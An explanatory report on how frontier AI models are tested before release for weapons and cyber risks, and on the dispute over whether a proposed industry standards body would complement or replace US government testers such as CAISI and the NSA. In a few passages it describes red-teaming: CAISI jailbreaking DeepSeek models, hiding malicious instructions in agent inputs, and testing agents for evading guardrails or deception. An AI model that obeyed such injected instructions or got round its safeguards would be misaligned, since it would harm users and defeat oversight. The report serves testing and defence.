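# Private and government testing of frontier AI for catastrophic risks: complement or replacement

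## The question and how it arose

Developers test frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, before release to find out whether they could help someone make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon or carry out a damaging cyberattack. Government bodies in the United States and Britain also run their own tests. In 2026 the heads of the leading American AI companies proposed a private standards body, financed mostly by the industry, that would write the test protocols for frontier models and perhaps run the tests as well. This body might work alongside the government testers or replace them. The choice matters because security agencies have secret knowledge of weapons and foreign attackers, while the companies have the models, the engineers and most of the money.

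### What a test measures

The basic test is a capability evaluation, which measures what a model can do, whether or not its released version would refuse. In cyber, a tester might build a copy of a small company's network with a known weakness, give the model control of one machine, and record whether it finds the weakness, writes code to exploit it, and reaches the target files. Refusals would hide some of what the model can do, so developers frequently give CAISI, the testing centre in the US Commerce Department, versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, according to the centre's May 2026 announcement, EIN Presswire's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind*.

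In a safeguard test, the tester leaves the refusals, filters and monitoring in place and tries to get dangerous help. Researchers at Amazon did this to Anthropic's Fable 5 model in June 2026. According to Anthropic, as reported by TechCentral, the researchers simply asked the model to read a codebase and fix its flaws. It found vulnerabilities and in one case wrote exploit code.

Anthropic disputed how serious this was and showed that less capable rival models could do the same. Its defence was a claim about uplift, which is how much better people do at a harmful task with the model than with the tools they already had. The most direct way to measure uplift in biology is a trial in which volunteers without laboratory training try to carry out the steps for growing a harmless virus. One group has the model and the internet, and the other has only the internet. The difference between their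 success rates is the uplift. Such a trial requires volunteers, lab space and weeks of work, so a tester with little time will be tempted to infer uplift from a capability score instead. That inference is unreliable because a model may answer hard virology questions without enabling a novice to do the lab work.

The value of a safeguard test depends on how the developer plans to release the model. A developer that runs the model as an online service can watch for misuse and repair a filter that fails. If the developer publishes the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), users can remove the safeguards and no authority can recall the copies, so the tester has to rely almost entirely on measuring capability and uplift.

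### Who tests now

Developers test their own models first. Google DeepMind (2025) runs "early-warning evaluations" against critical capability levels, which are thresholds for severe harm. It then decides for itself whether the remaining risk is acceptable. In April 2026 it added a lower tier of "tracked" levels to spot less extreme risks sooner.

Some developers also bring in third-party evaluators, organisations that are neither developers nor governments. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, have both promoted such evaluators. But developers can limit the evaluators' access and ignore their findings, a weakness mentioned in the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026).

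Governments have set up civilian institutes to do this testing. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests frontier models and publishes some of its findings. President Biden created the American institute by executive order in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, and told the industry that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards". Its tasks still included unclassified evaluations of cyber, biological and chemical risks, under voluntary agreements with developers, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches ‘Safety’ in AISI Rebrand*. At the end of September 2026, President Trump directed federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", as Tom's Hardware reported in *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super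 Intelligence'* (2026). By mid-October the centre had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. This report calls it CAISI, the name under which it signed its current testing agreements.

By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. That month it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, in addition to earlier partnerships it had renegotiated.

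The last group is the security agencies. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, explains that the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles signals intelligence and codebreaking, runs a classified test of cyber capability under an executive order of June 2026. In a classified evaluation, the questions, grading or results are secret by law and open only to people with a security clearance. Civilian and secret work are not fully separate. CAISI's May agreements allow testing in classified environments, and CAISI convenes the TRAINS Taskforce, through which experts from across the government give feedback on evaluations and sometimes take part in them.

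### The events of 2026

The Trump administration had taken a hands-off approach to AI until the cyber capabilities of Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed officials and business leaders. Trump planned to sign a broad executive order on 21 May but postponed it because he did not like "certain aspects" of it. *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) says the delay reportedly followed calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other technology leaders. On 2 June he signed a narrower text, Executive Order 14409, which set up voluntary pre-release access for the government alongside the classified cyber test. Earlier drafts had reportedly given the government 90 days with a model, while the final version allows up to 30. A&O Shearman's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order on AI and Cybersecurity* calls this the most significant change.

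The agencies had 60 days to design the voluntary scheme. Before they finished, later in June, the Commerce Department put Fable 5 and its sister model Mythos 5 under export controls, days after their launch and after the Amazon researchers' finding. Anthropic switched both models off worldwide for about two weeks. Hoping to avoid the same controls, OpenAI at first released GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had vetted. Both companies thought the government had overreacted.

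On 14 July Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed the standards body in an essay, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private organisation that polices American brokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). In an interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, he called the June crackdown "a bit of a wake-up call". Altman, Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella praised the plan.

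A government version followed within a week. *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a Bloomberg story carried by Claims Journal, reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a proposal for an independent regulator that would report to the SEC. Officials circulated a draft executive order for a self-regulatory organisation, a private body that makes and enforces rules for its own industry. The draft stalled in August, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. The administration finished the voluntary testing framework under the June order that month, but had still not published the text by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

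Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had been holding working-group meetings since July, and on 15 September OpenAI confirmed that the three were planning an AI standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* gave more detail on 24 September. The companies hoped to launch the body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), by the end of the year or early in 2027, without government oversight. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that they had first wanted federal oversight and settled for a body without it after the White House draft failed to win enough support inside the administration.

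On 29 September the heads of six companies signed a voluntary accord with Trump on internal controls and outside auditors. On 4 October Trump set up a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and gave it 120 days to recommend how to oversee AI. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) describes the appointment and its terms. A report that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House followed eight days later, relayed by Reuters in CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*.

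Legislators and states pushed in the other direction. On 10 November Representatives Josh Gottheimer (Democrat) and Mike Lawler (Republican) introduced the American AI Security Act, which would require NSA review before a developer releases a powerful model. On 18 November Governor Gavin Newsom of California published recommendations that the state, not companies, should set baseline standards and require independent testing, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). In early December the accord's signatories agreed with the White House to hire external auditors by 31 December. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists this deadline among several dates.

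Three relevant events are therefore expected within a few weeks of each other. SAFA's founders hoped to open around the turn of the year. Democrats, several of whom want binding rules for AI, then take over Congress, and Clayton's recommendations are due at the start of February 2027.

### Two ways to replace a government tester

People who argue about whether a private body would "replace" government testing often mean different things. Congress or the president could order agencies to stop testing and accept the private body's results. Or, without such an order, an agency could keep its name and legal mandate but lose the money, access or purpose that made its tests matter.

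No prominent party in the American debate openly proposes deliberately replacing government testing with private testing. Hassabis comes closest to offering a full substitute, since he wants the private body's test to become a condition of sale in the US market once it has proved itself. But ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action* quotes him describing the body as "working with appropriate federal agencies and the US National Labs" on tests that bear on national security. Amodei wants a larger government role, with a federal agency modeled on the aviation regulator that could block releases from its first day. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* contrasts this with Altman's preference for a US-led international forum that would certify countries and companies. According to etnet's *【ＡＩ】Anthropic、OpenAI及Google擬合作成立AI產業安全標準機構* (2026), Altman has also said that the leading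 laboratories must set up a safety standards body even without Washington's support. But his company has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and backing, which suggests he does not want it closed.

Sacks's position is harder to classify. In July he said the push for government approval of models had helped a Chinese rival catch up. That is an objection to a government veto, and someone who holds it could still let agencies test models. Bessent's plan was too vague to classify because it remained unclear what assessments the new regulator would call for. SAFA has published no charter, so what is known about its founders' intentions comes from unnamed people who spoke to reporters.

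Private testing could replace government testing in practice even if nobody advocates it, and parts of this shift are already visible. CAISI receives $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, and its access to models depends on voluntary agreements. The standards body would also compete with it for time before release, because Hassabis asks developers to share a model up to 30 days ahead and the June order gives the government a window of up to 30 days as well. A developer could work with both, but one in a hurry may prefer the tester it helps to pay for. Logan Koepke of the civil rights group Upturn questioned the purpose of government testing in comments to the Associated Press in November. If the largest companies build their own evaluation systems and hire outside evaluators, he asked, "what role does government testing actually play in that scenario?"

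An argument from people involved in the SAFA plan shows how private testing could come to replace government testing. They reportedly said that CAISI may lack the technical capacity and funding to test the most advanced models, and the companies were still discussing whether SAFA should test models itself. The source is *গুগল, ওপেনএআই ও অ্যানথ্রপিকের যৌথ এআই নিরাপত্তা সংস্থা গঠনের উদ্যোগ*, a summary by the Bengali newspaper Prothom Alo of a report in The Information, so the exact wording deserves little weight. CAISI's weakness becomes a reason to build a private tester, and once that tester exists, a budget committee has less reason to fix the weakness.

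Critics of self-regulation treat the danger as real. Graham Steele's *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader* (Roosevelt Institute, 2026) draws on the history of financial regulation to argue that self-regulatory bodies can play a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight. Gottheimer argues that outside testers can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews (MeriTalk, *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*). He has a stake in this argument because he is promoting a bill that would give those reviews to the NSA. Still, his point about clearances suggests that private testing could displace CAISI's unclassified work much more easily than the NSA's classified test. A private body with good engineers could do much of that unclassified work, and CAISI, a small civilian centre without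 a permanent director, is poorly placed to resist.

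## Classified government tests of weapons and cyber capability

The security agencies' secret knowledge and clearances add more to tests for some weapons than for others. Testers cannot grade some dangerous answers in the nuclear field without secret information, but they can find most of what they need for biology and much of cyber in journals or public code.

### How a classified evaluation works

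The NSA's procedure is secret, so outsiders have to infer its steps from the June order, press accounts of the framework that followed, and Anthropic's description of its nuclear testing.

Experts on each threat write the test questions. The nuclear experts work for the Energy Department and its laboratories, and the cyber experts work mostly for the NSA. A good question is about a step where real attackers get stuck, because help with that step would change what they can do. A set of questions can therefore be secret even when each one looks harmless, since anyone who read them all would learn which steps are hard.

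The correct answers are even more sensitive. A tester might ask a model how to fix a fault in a weapon design and get three methods, all of which may be guesses. An expert who marks the second method as right confirms a secret, and the marked sheet then needs the same protection as a government document on the subject. Even a score alone can be a problem, because an attacker who sees a high score on a narrow topic learns which model to try.

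Secret test questions also limit where the model can run. A tester cannot type them into a company's ordinary online service, because the text would pass through computers whose operators have no clearance. The developer must either install a copy on isolated government machines or build a protected service that the agency approves. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) notes that "access" could mean a company-controlled service or a version inside a government environment. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that under the administration's unpublished framework, officials would store the models in high-security environments, restrict which employees could use them and keep detailed logs. An isolated copy suits a capability evaluation better than a safeguard test, because the developer's live monitoring of accounts is part of its online service and is not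 included with the weights.

Cyber tests are the easiest to grade because a computer can record whether the model reached the target file. In weapons tests, an expert with a security clearance usually has to read the model's answer and judge whether it would work. Two experts may disagree, and nobody without access to the test can check which of them was right.

Finally, officials decide who learns the result. The developer may receive the full assessment, a general warning or only a list of subjects to block, depending on what its staff have clearance to read. Officials can publish a summary for everyone else or release nothing.

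### Nuclear weapons and Restricted Data

The case for a government tester is strongest for nuclear weapons, because of an unusual American law. Congress created a category called Restricted Data in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 and kept it in the 1954 Act of the same name, which contains the current definition. The category covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons, on the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), and on the use of that material to produce energy. The only exceptions are data the government has declassified or removed from the category.

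Restricted Data falls under the Act from the moment it exists, whereas most government secrets become secret only when an official classifies them. Lawyers therefore call it "born secret". The government reads the Act as covering even data that a private person worked out from public sources, but the courts have never fully tested that reading. In 1979 the government obtained an order stopping *The Progressive*, a magazine, from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case after a newspaper published similar material.

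Private testers who get a sound weapon design out of a model may be holding Restricted Data without a clearance. They face no such legal risk if the design is wrong, but they probably cannot tell whether it is. They also cannot ask a weapons scientist, who would break the law by confirming the design to someone without a clearance.

Anthropic dealt with this by bringing in the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department agency that maintains the American nuclear stockpile. For a year, NNSA staff red-teamed the company's Claude models in a secure environment, deliberately trying to draw out dangerous answers. According to Anthropic, the agency then drew up a list of indicators that separate worrying conversations about weapons from ordinary ones about energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level that allowed sharing with the company. Anthropic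 says its staff used the list to build a classifier, a program that labels conversations automatically.

Testing the classifier raised a second secrecy problem. The NNSA could not reveal certain information and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations, so they used invented prompts. Anthropic generated more than 300 (FedScoop, *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*), starting from examples the agency provided. It ran them through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked the scores against the correct labels. Anthropic then adjusted the classifier and repeated the process.

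In this test the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts, raised no false alarms, and labelled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. Every error was therefore a missed harmful prompt. Since the classifier missed 5.2% of the harmful prompts and those misses made up 3.8% of all prompts, about 73% of the prompts (3.8/5.2) were harmful. In a set of 300, only about 80 would have been benign, and zero false alarms on 80 prompts is statistically compatible with a true false-alarm rate of nearly 4%. Real traffic contains very few harmful nuclear conversations, so even a 1% false-alarm rate could produce more false alarms than correct detections.

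The classifier produced some false alarms when Anthropic ran it on part of its real traffic. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, it flagged conversations that were only about current affairs. A second tool, which reviews several flagged conversations together, correctly identified them as harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own red-teamers, who did not know it was running.

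The published numbers all concern a safeguard, the filter. The NNSA spent a year red-teaming Claude, but its findings on how far the model could help someone build a weapon remain unpublished. This is probably unavoidable, because the capability evaluation needed Restricted Data. The filter needed it only at the start. Once the agency had reduced its knowledge to a shareable list, people without clearance could build and run the tool, and Anthropic said it would share the approach through the Frontier Model Forum, the AI companies' industry group. A private standards body could maintain such a filter and check that every developer has one, but it could not write the first list or update it as the threat changes.

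Nuclear secrets may matter less than they seem to, because the basic physics has been public for decades and most would-be builders would find plutonium or enriched uranium far harder to get than the knowledge they lack. This suggests that the NNSA's test matters most for states and well-supplied groups, which might get the material but lack the design. The case for refusing every question about weapon design is weaker. A developer could do this without knowing which answers are right, and it would stop crude requests, but it would also block legitimate nuclear engineering coursework, and an expert would have to decide what a narrower filter should block.

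### Biological, chemical and radiological weapons

No American law automatically classifies biological knowledge from the moment it is created. Officials can classify what the government itself finds out, such as intelligence on a foreign weapons programme, but much of the research that worries testers was done for ordinary medical purposes and published in journals. A virologist outside government can therefore write hard test questions and grade a model's answers without a security clearance.

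The agencies know which groups have tried to make these weapons, which materials they chose and at what stage they failed. If a past programme failed at one stage of production, a model that helps with that stage deserves more concern than its average score alone would justify. Government laboratories can also handle dangerous pathogens and chemicals that few private testers could hold, so they can check whether a model's instructions work.

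CAISI reaches this expertise through the TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security) Taskforce. The Commerce Department set it up in November 2024 with members from the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and from the National Institutes of Health. CAISI's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists CAISI's current duties, which include developing evaluation methods and running tests with those three departments and the intelligence agencies. No public record shows how often the taskforce changes a test or whether it has ever persuaded a developer to delay a model.

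Chemistry testing offers a rare public example of how the government and a private company can divide the work. In October 2026 Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models, published DualChem, the first benchmark from its partnership with CAISI. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for comparing models. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), the two work under a joint research agreement they announced in February 2025. The government chose chemistry as the subject. Experts wrote 600 questions on topics such as molecular design and synthesis, and evaluators with doctoral-level training reviewed them. The questions are deliberately ambiguous, in that a chemist might ask one for an honest reason, but the same process could help make something harmful.

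Scale ran about 30 frontier models on the benchmark. Accuracy was generally about 50%, and the best model reached roughly 67%. The models often identified a possible harmful use for a question but answered it anyway. Scale's researchers had expected more refusals where the risk was high and the benefit low, but they didn't find that pattern.

These results are better evidence about safeguards than about uplift. An accuracy of 67% does not show that a novice could produce anything dangerous, because DualChem does not compare people attempting the work with and without a model. Private groups have run such comparisons in biology. The finding about refusals is more useful because it points to a fault that developers can fix.

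DualChem also shows that a test can be confidential without being classified. Scale withholds the questions because training on them would raise a model's scores without making it better at chemistry. A contract and good computer security are enough to keep them secret. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, said that the government should still analyse the findings and make the policy decisions, but that his company could build similar tests "over and over again" in other fields. He would like to sell that service, so his claim deserves some scepticism. Even so, a private company has already done most of the technical work on a test that a government agency wanted.

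Radiological weapons get the least public attention of the four. They spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, for example with an ordinary bomb, so most of the relevant knowledge falls outside Restricted Data. The sensitive facts are where strong radioactive sources are kept and how well their owners guard them. A model trained on public text should not be able to reveal these facts. If it can, the urgent task is to remove the leaked information from public view, which only the owner of the radioactive source or the authorities can do.

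Classified knowledge therefore helps testers mostly in choosing what to ask and in deciding how worried to be about the result. Sceptics answer that testers can rely on it too much even for this. Intelligence about past programmes describes people who had no capable model to help them, and the next attacker may get stuck at a different point. Independent scientists trying many different routes might find a danger that a test based on past cases would miss.

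### What Executive Order 14409 asks

Cyber is the area where the government has gone furthest towards a formal classified test. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), sets out the scheme in a single section.

First, the agencies must develop a classified benchmarking process to assess the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. They must also set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA director decides this after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science and technology adviser, the head of the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA and, where appropriate, others from the Defense Department (which the order calls the Department of War).

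Second, the agencies must design a voluntary framework with developers. A developer can ask the government whether a model under development meets the definition. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before a limited release to "other trusted partners", and can help choose those partners. The public launch may come later. The work was due on 1 August, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

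Third, nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence or permit for new models. A developer can decline to take part, and the order sets no penalty for declining.

The benchmark covers only cyber capability. The order does not mention biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons, so testing for those risks still depends on CAISI's agreements and on arrangements such as the one between Anthropic and the NNSA. The order does not name CAISI either. The Commerce Department's role is to be consulted, through the director of NIST.

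The White House narrowed the scheme further when it wrote the framework, which covers only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. Axios reported that neither of the last two terms was clearly defined. Excluding open-weight models is hard to defend on safety grounds, since a test before release is the only chance to catch a serious problem in them, but it fits the administration's record of avoiding restrictions on open models.

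Secrecy has drawn the most criticism. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), the threshold is classified, and officials share it with developers and researchers only "as appropriate". Companies want to know early whether a model in training is likely to cross it. Breaking Defense (2026) pointed out that companies cannot opt out of the NSA's oversight, although most of the scheme is voluntary. The agency can assess a model obtained in some other way, and the order gives developers no procedure for contesting the outcome.

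A government has decent reasons to keep a threshold secret. A public one might show foreign attackers which techniques American defenders cannot yet stop, and a developer could train a model to score just below it. Training to the score is a risk with any published test, though, and withholding questions prevents most of it. A government could publish the threshold in general terms, such as the ability to take over a defended company network without human help, and keep the actual tasks secret.

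In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Iris Liu objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, so no outsider with technical expertise can catch its mistakes. She proposes giving the assessment to federally funded research centres such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which have secure facilities and technical staff and do not depend on AI companies for money. Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision. Liu accepts that another assessor would add delay and expense. Her plan matters to the argument over private testing because it would let organisations outside the government work with secrets without relying on the industry's money.

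Another reason for the NSA to want early access is that it uses these models itself. In late August its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said, "We want access to all the models." Defense One also reported that the agency was already trying out a version of Anthropic's Mythos, and cited a *New York Times* report that the NSA was using the model to test the defences of American military networks and to look for weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones. Using the models should make the NSA a better judge of what they can do in an attack. It also gives the agency an interest in getting capable hacking models to its own staff quickly, and a reason to keep quiet about techniques it wants to use.

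Kosiba did not say which companies were taking part or whether any had handed over an unreleased model. His remarks therefore do not show that the voluntary programme was running at the end of August.

### The NSA and the Commerce Department

The order left open who should lead government testing, and officials had already been arguing about it for weeks. *In turf battle over AI, U.S. spy agencies vie for more sway*, by Zakrzewski, Nakashima and Tiku, reported in May that the administration was sharply split over a plan to give the intelligence agencies a bigger part in evaluating models. At a conference that month, Jim Himes, a Democratic congressman from Connecticut, said the government's "real computational brains" were at the NSA and that it would be "insane" not to give the agency the most capable hacking tools (Defense One, 2026).

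The Commerce Department's CAISI was a practical option for testing frontier models. Lawfare noted that the centre had a head start in building the necessary staff and equipment, while the intelligence agencies had deep expertise in cybersecurity. As a civilian body, CAISI could also share its findings with the public and other researchers.

The quarrel soon affected CAISI's work. CAISI took down its web page about the new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI shortly after putting it up. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reports that the White House had told it to do so while officials finished the order. After Trump signed the order, officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told CAISI to temporarily stop publishing its assessments. Some of their colleagues were annoyed because they thought the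 order had assigned a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

OpenAI supported CAISI in talks with the administration. Sacks and other White House advisers disliked the whole direction and warned that an overzealous testing process could slow deployment whoever ran it. By October the White House had moved closer to direct control. CNA reported that the three CAISI officials due to move to the White House would answer to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser.

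The two sides were mostly arguing about different tests. The NSA is the better judge of whether a model could break into a well-guarded foreign or military network. It is much less able to judge whether a model helps someone culture a virus, and the order does not direct it to do so. If the cyber test pulls staff and attention away from CAISI, the government's testing of biological and chemical risks could get worse without anyone intending it, which would leave a gap for a private body to fill.

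### CAISI's record and the British tests

CAISI now has pre-release testing arrangements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic, which are all the major American frontier laboratories, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* gave a total of more than 40 evaluations in May. NIST did not say how many models these covered, how they were divided among cyber, biology and chemistry, or how often a test led a developer to change something. The total is also hard to interpret because a short check of one skill and a month's work on an unreleased model might each count as one evaluation.

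CAISI's published evaluations give more detail about its methods. In September 2025 it reported on three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, comparing them with American models on 19 benchmarks. To test safeguards, CAISI used a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request to get round a model's refusals. DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI also hid malicious instructions in material given to agents (programs that carry out tasks by themselves). Agents built on the DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely to follow those instructions as agents built on the American models.

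CAISI, a civilian centre inside the Commerce Department, has an obvious interest in finding American products superior. But DeepSeek publishes its weights, so anyone who doubts CAISI's result can download the model and try a similar test. No outsider can do this with CAISI's work on unreleased American models. CAISI has also assessed GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from another Chinese company, Z.ai. It has therefore been looking at the kind of model that the White House framework leaves out.

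Britain offers the clearest evidence that a government can test dangerous cyber skills and publish the results. Its AI Security Institute (UK AISI) gave Mythos Preview, an early version of an Anthropic model, a series of "capture the flag" tasks, in which a model must exploit a weakness in a computer system to reach a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of the expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. Each model's score is an average over five runs, with up to 50 million tokens (the small pieces of text a model reads and writes).

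These tasks test one skill at a time. A real attacker has to string many steps together across several machines, so UK AISI built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". An attack on it takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and the institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Quinn's *Is Mythos as Dangerous as Anthropic Claims?* reports that Mythos Preview did worse on long chains of this kind than on the isolated tasks, and that the researchers could not determine whether it could attack a well-defended system.

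These figures give an attacker little help, because a model's 73% pass rate on a set of hidden tasks does not reveal how to break into a network. Banks, hospitals and lawmakers can still learn from it that they should prepare for a more capable attacker. UK AISI may withhold dangerous details, but it can still release a test's design and overall scores.

Secret knowledge is more valuable for testing whether a model can defeat active defenders, which the British test did not establish. The answer depends on how the defences work, which foreign tools they face and which unrepaired flaws remain. The NSA knows these things about military networks and cannot publish them, but it may not be the only possible source. Large banks and cloud companies also run well-defended networks, and a private tester could build a realistic range with their help without learning state secrets.

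## Private testers and the proposed standards body

A private tester does not need state secrets for much of this work. Hassabis has published the most detailed plan for a body to do this testing, and his company is planning its own version, SAFA, with OpenAI and Anthropic. Private groups have been running their own biology and cyber tests, and the results are the best guide to what such a body could do.

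### Hassabis's design

Under the plan Hassabis set out in July, the standards body would choose benchmarks and set thresholds on them. A model that reached the thresholds would count as "Frontier-class", and its developer would become a "Frontier Lab". California's 2025 law on frontier models instead classifies models by the amount of computation used to train them. Benchmarks should track the danger more closely, because a developer with clever methods can train a strong model with modest computation. But general tests of reasoning or coding could miss a specialised model that was trained on genetic sequences and can help design a virus. Hassabis would exempt models below the thresholds, such as those from startups and universities, so whether his plan would cover a model like this depends on benchmarks he hasn't named.

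The scheme could cover both American and foreign models, whether open-weight or closed. That would make it broader than the White House framework, which excludes open-weight models.

At first, a Frontier Lab would share its model voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Because 30 days is the maximum, a company could hand over its model three days before launch and still follow the plan. The body would test for dangerous skills in cybersecurity, biology and other high-risk fields, and for agents that try to get round their guardrails or show signs of deception. Hassabis adds some checks of good practice, such as whether the company watermarks AI-generated images and whether people can read the model's written reasoning. This is a lot to test in a month. A serious biology test takes longer than checking a watermark, so a body short of time would be tempted to concentrate on the easier checks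 and rush the biology.

Some of the plan concerns companies more than their models. Hassabis would encourage Frontier Labs to publish model cards (technical descriptions of a model and its tests), secure their computers, vet key staff and pay for safety research. They would also work with the body to fix critical flaws found after release.

The body would change its tests about once a quarter at first, replacing any benchmark on which every leading model scores close to 100%, since it can no longer be used to compare them. The developers would help to write the early tests, which is sensible because they know their newest models best. But a company wants a low score on a test of dangerous skills, and if it has seen the questions, it might remove only the knowledge they cover from its model and leave closely related knowledge in place. Hassabis proposes that the body build up enough expertise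 to write its own "held-out" tests, which the developers would not see, but he gives no date for this. Until then, the results would be least reliable for the companies that helped to write the tests.

The body would work with federal agencies and the national laboratories on national security. Hassabis therefore accepts that a private organisation can't do this work alone, but he doesn't say how they would divide it. He makes the standards body responsible for the assessment protocols, but a nuclear protocol has to specify which answers are dangerous, which the body could not do without Restricted Data. The most workable reading is that the agencies would write and grade the secret tests, while the body would set common rules for how they are run, such as how many attempts a model gets and which version the developer must supply.

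In the last stage, once the protocol had proved "effective and robust", a Frontier model would have to pass it before anyone could deploy it in the American market. Hassabis doesn't say who would decide that the protocol had reached this point, or on what evidence. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, quotes a related complaint from Yoshua Bengio, a deep-learning pioneer and scientific director of the non-profit LawZero. Bengio understood the pragmatic case for starting with a voluntary scheme but wanted a "clear and precise roadmap" to a mandatory one, with independent audits of whether companies met the standards. Kahn also points out that a rule about sales in America would not reach a model that a foreign government built for its own armed forces, though such a model could be just as dangerous.

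Hassabis also wants the body to be able to coordinate a slowdown among the Frontier Labs if the danger becomes serious enough. That would be a much larger power than certifying products, and competitors who agree to slow down together risk breaking antitrust law.

### SAFA's planned functions and its status

SAFA, the body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning, would reportedly have a more modest role. The fullest account is 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, which summarised The Information's reporting in September. SAFA would support third-party testing before release, write rules for how developers report safety and security incidents, and specify how they should keep promises they have already made. It would also set up a system for qualifying independent auditors. The planners had not decided whether it should test models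 itself or how it would divide the work with CAISI.

Common rules for reporting incidents could be useful even if SAFA never tested a model. In 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed test runs that had reached real systems, and each company decided for itself what to disclose and when. With a shared definition of an incident, a tester could compare one company's record with another's and look for the same fault elsewhere.

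Qualifying auditors is the more sensitive job, because the companies being inspected would found the organisation that sets the entry standard. A standard would make it harder for companies to hire a friendly firm with little expertise, but it would also let that organisation decide which critics may inspect them.

Most of the possible leaders on the list Li relays have worked in government. They include Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to Trump; Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under Biden; and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state. The possible scientific advisers were Beth Barnes, the founder of the testing organisation METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Some people on the list had not heard from the planners. According to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By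 Early 2027* (2026), the companies had already approached Krishnan about becoming chief executive.

According to Li, SAFA has no government supervisor because the White House told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before it did anything more. It told them this after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia publicly opposed its draft order. Zuckerberg thinks each company should be responsible for the safety of its own products.

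The planners did not expect SAFA's first round of assessments to cover Meta or most developers of open-source models, though later rounds might if their models became capable enough. This is a weakness, because testing before release matters most for models with published weights. The three companies probably couldn't fix it without a law, since a private body can't assess a developer that declines to join. Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, objects to SAFA itself. In comments quoted by The Straits Times, he accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety and asked whose interests the rules would protect. If SAFA's standards later became a condition of sale, smaller companies would have to meet requirements written by their largest competitors.

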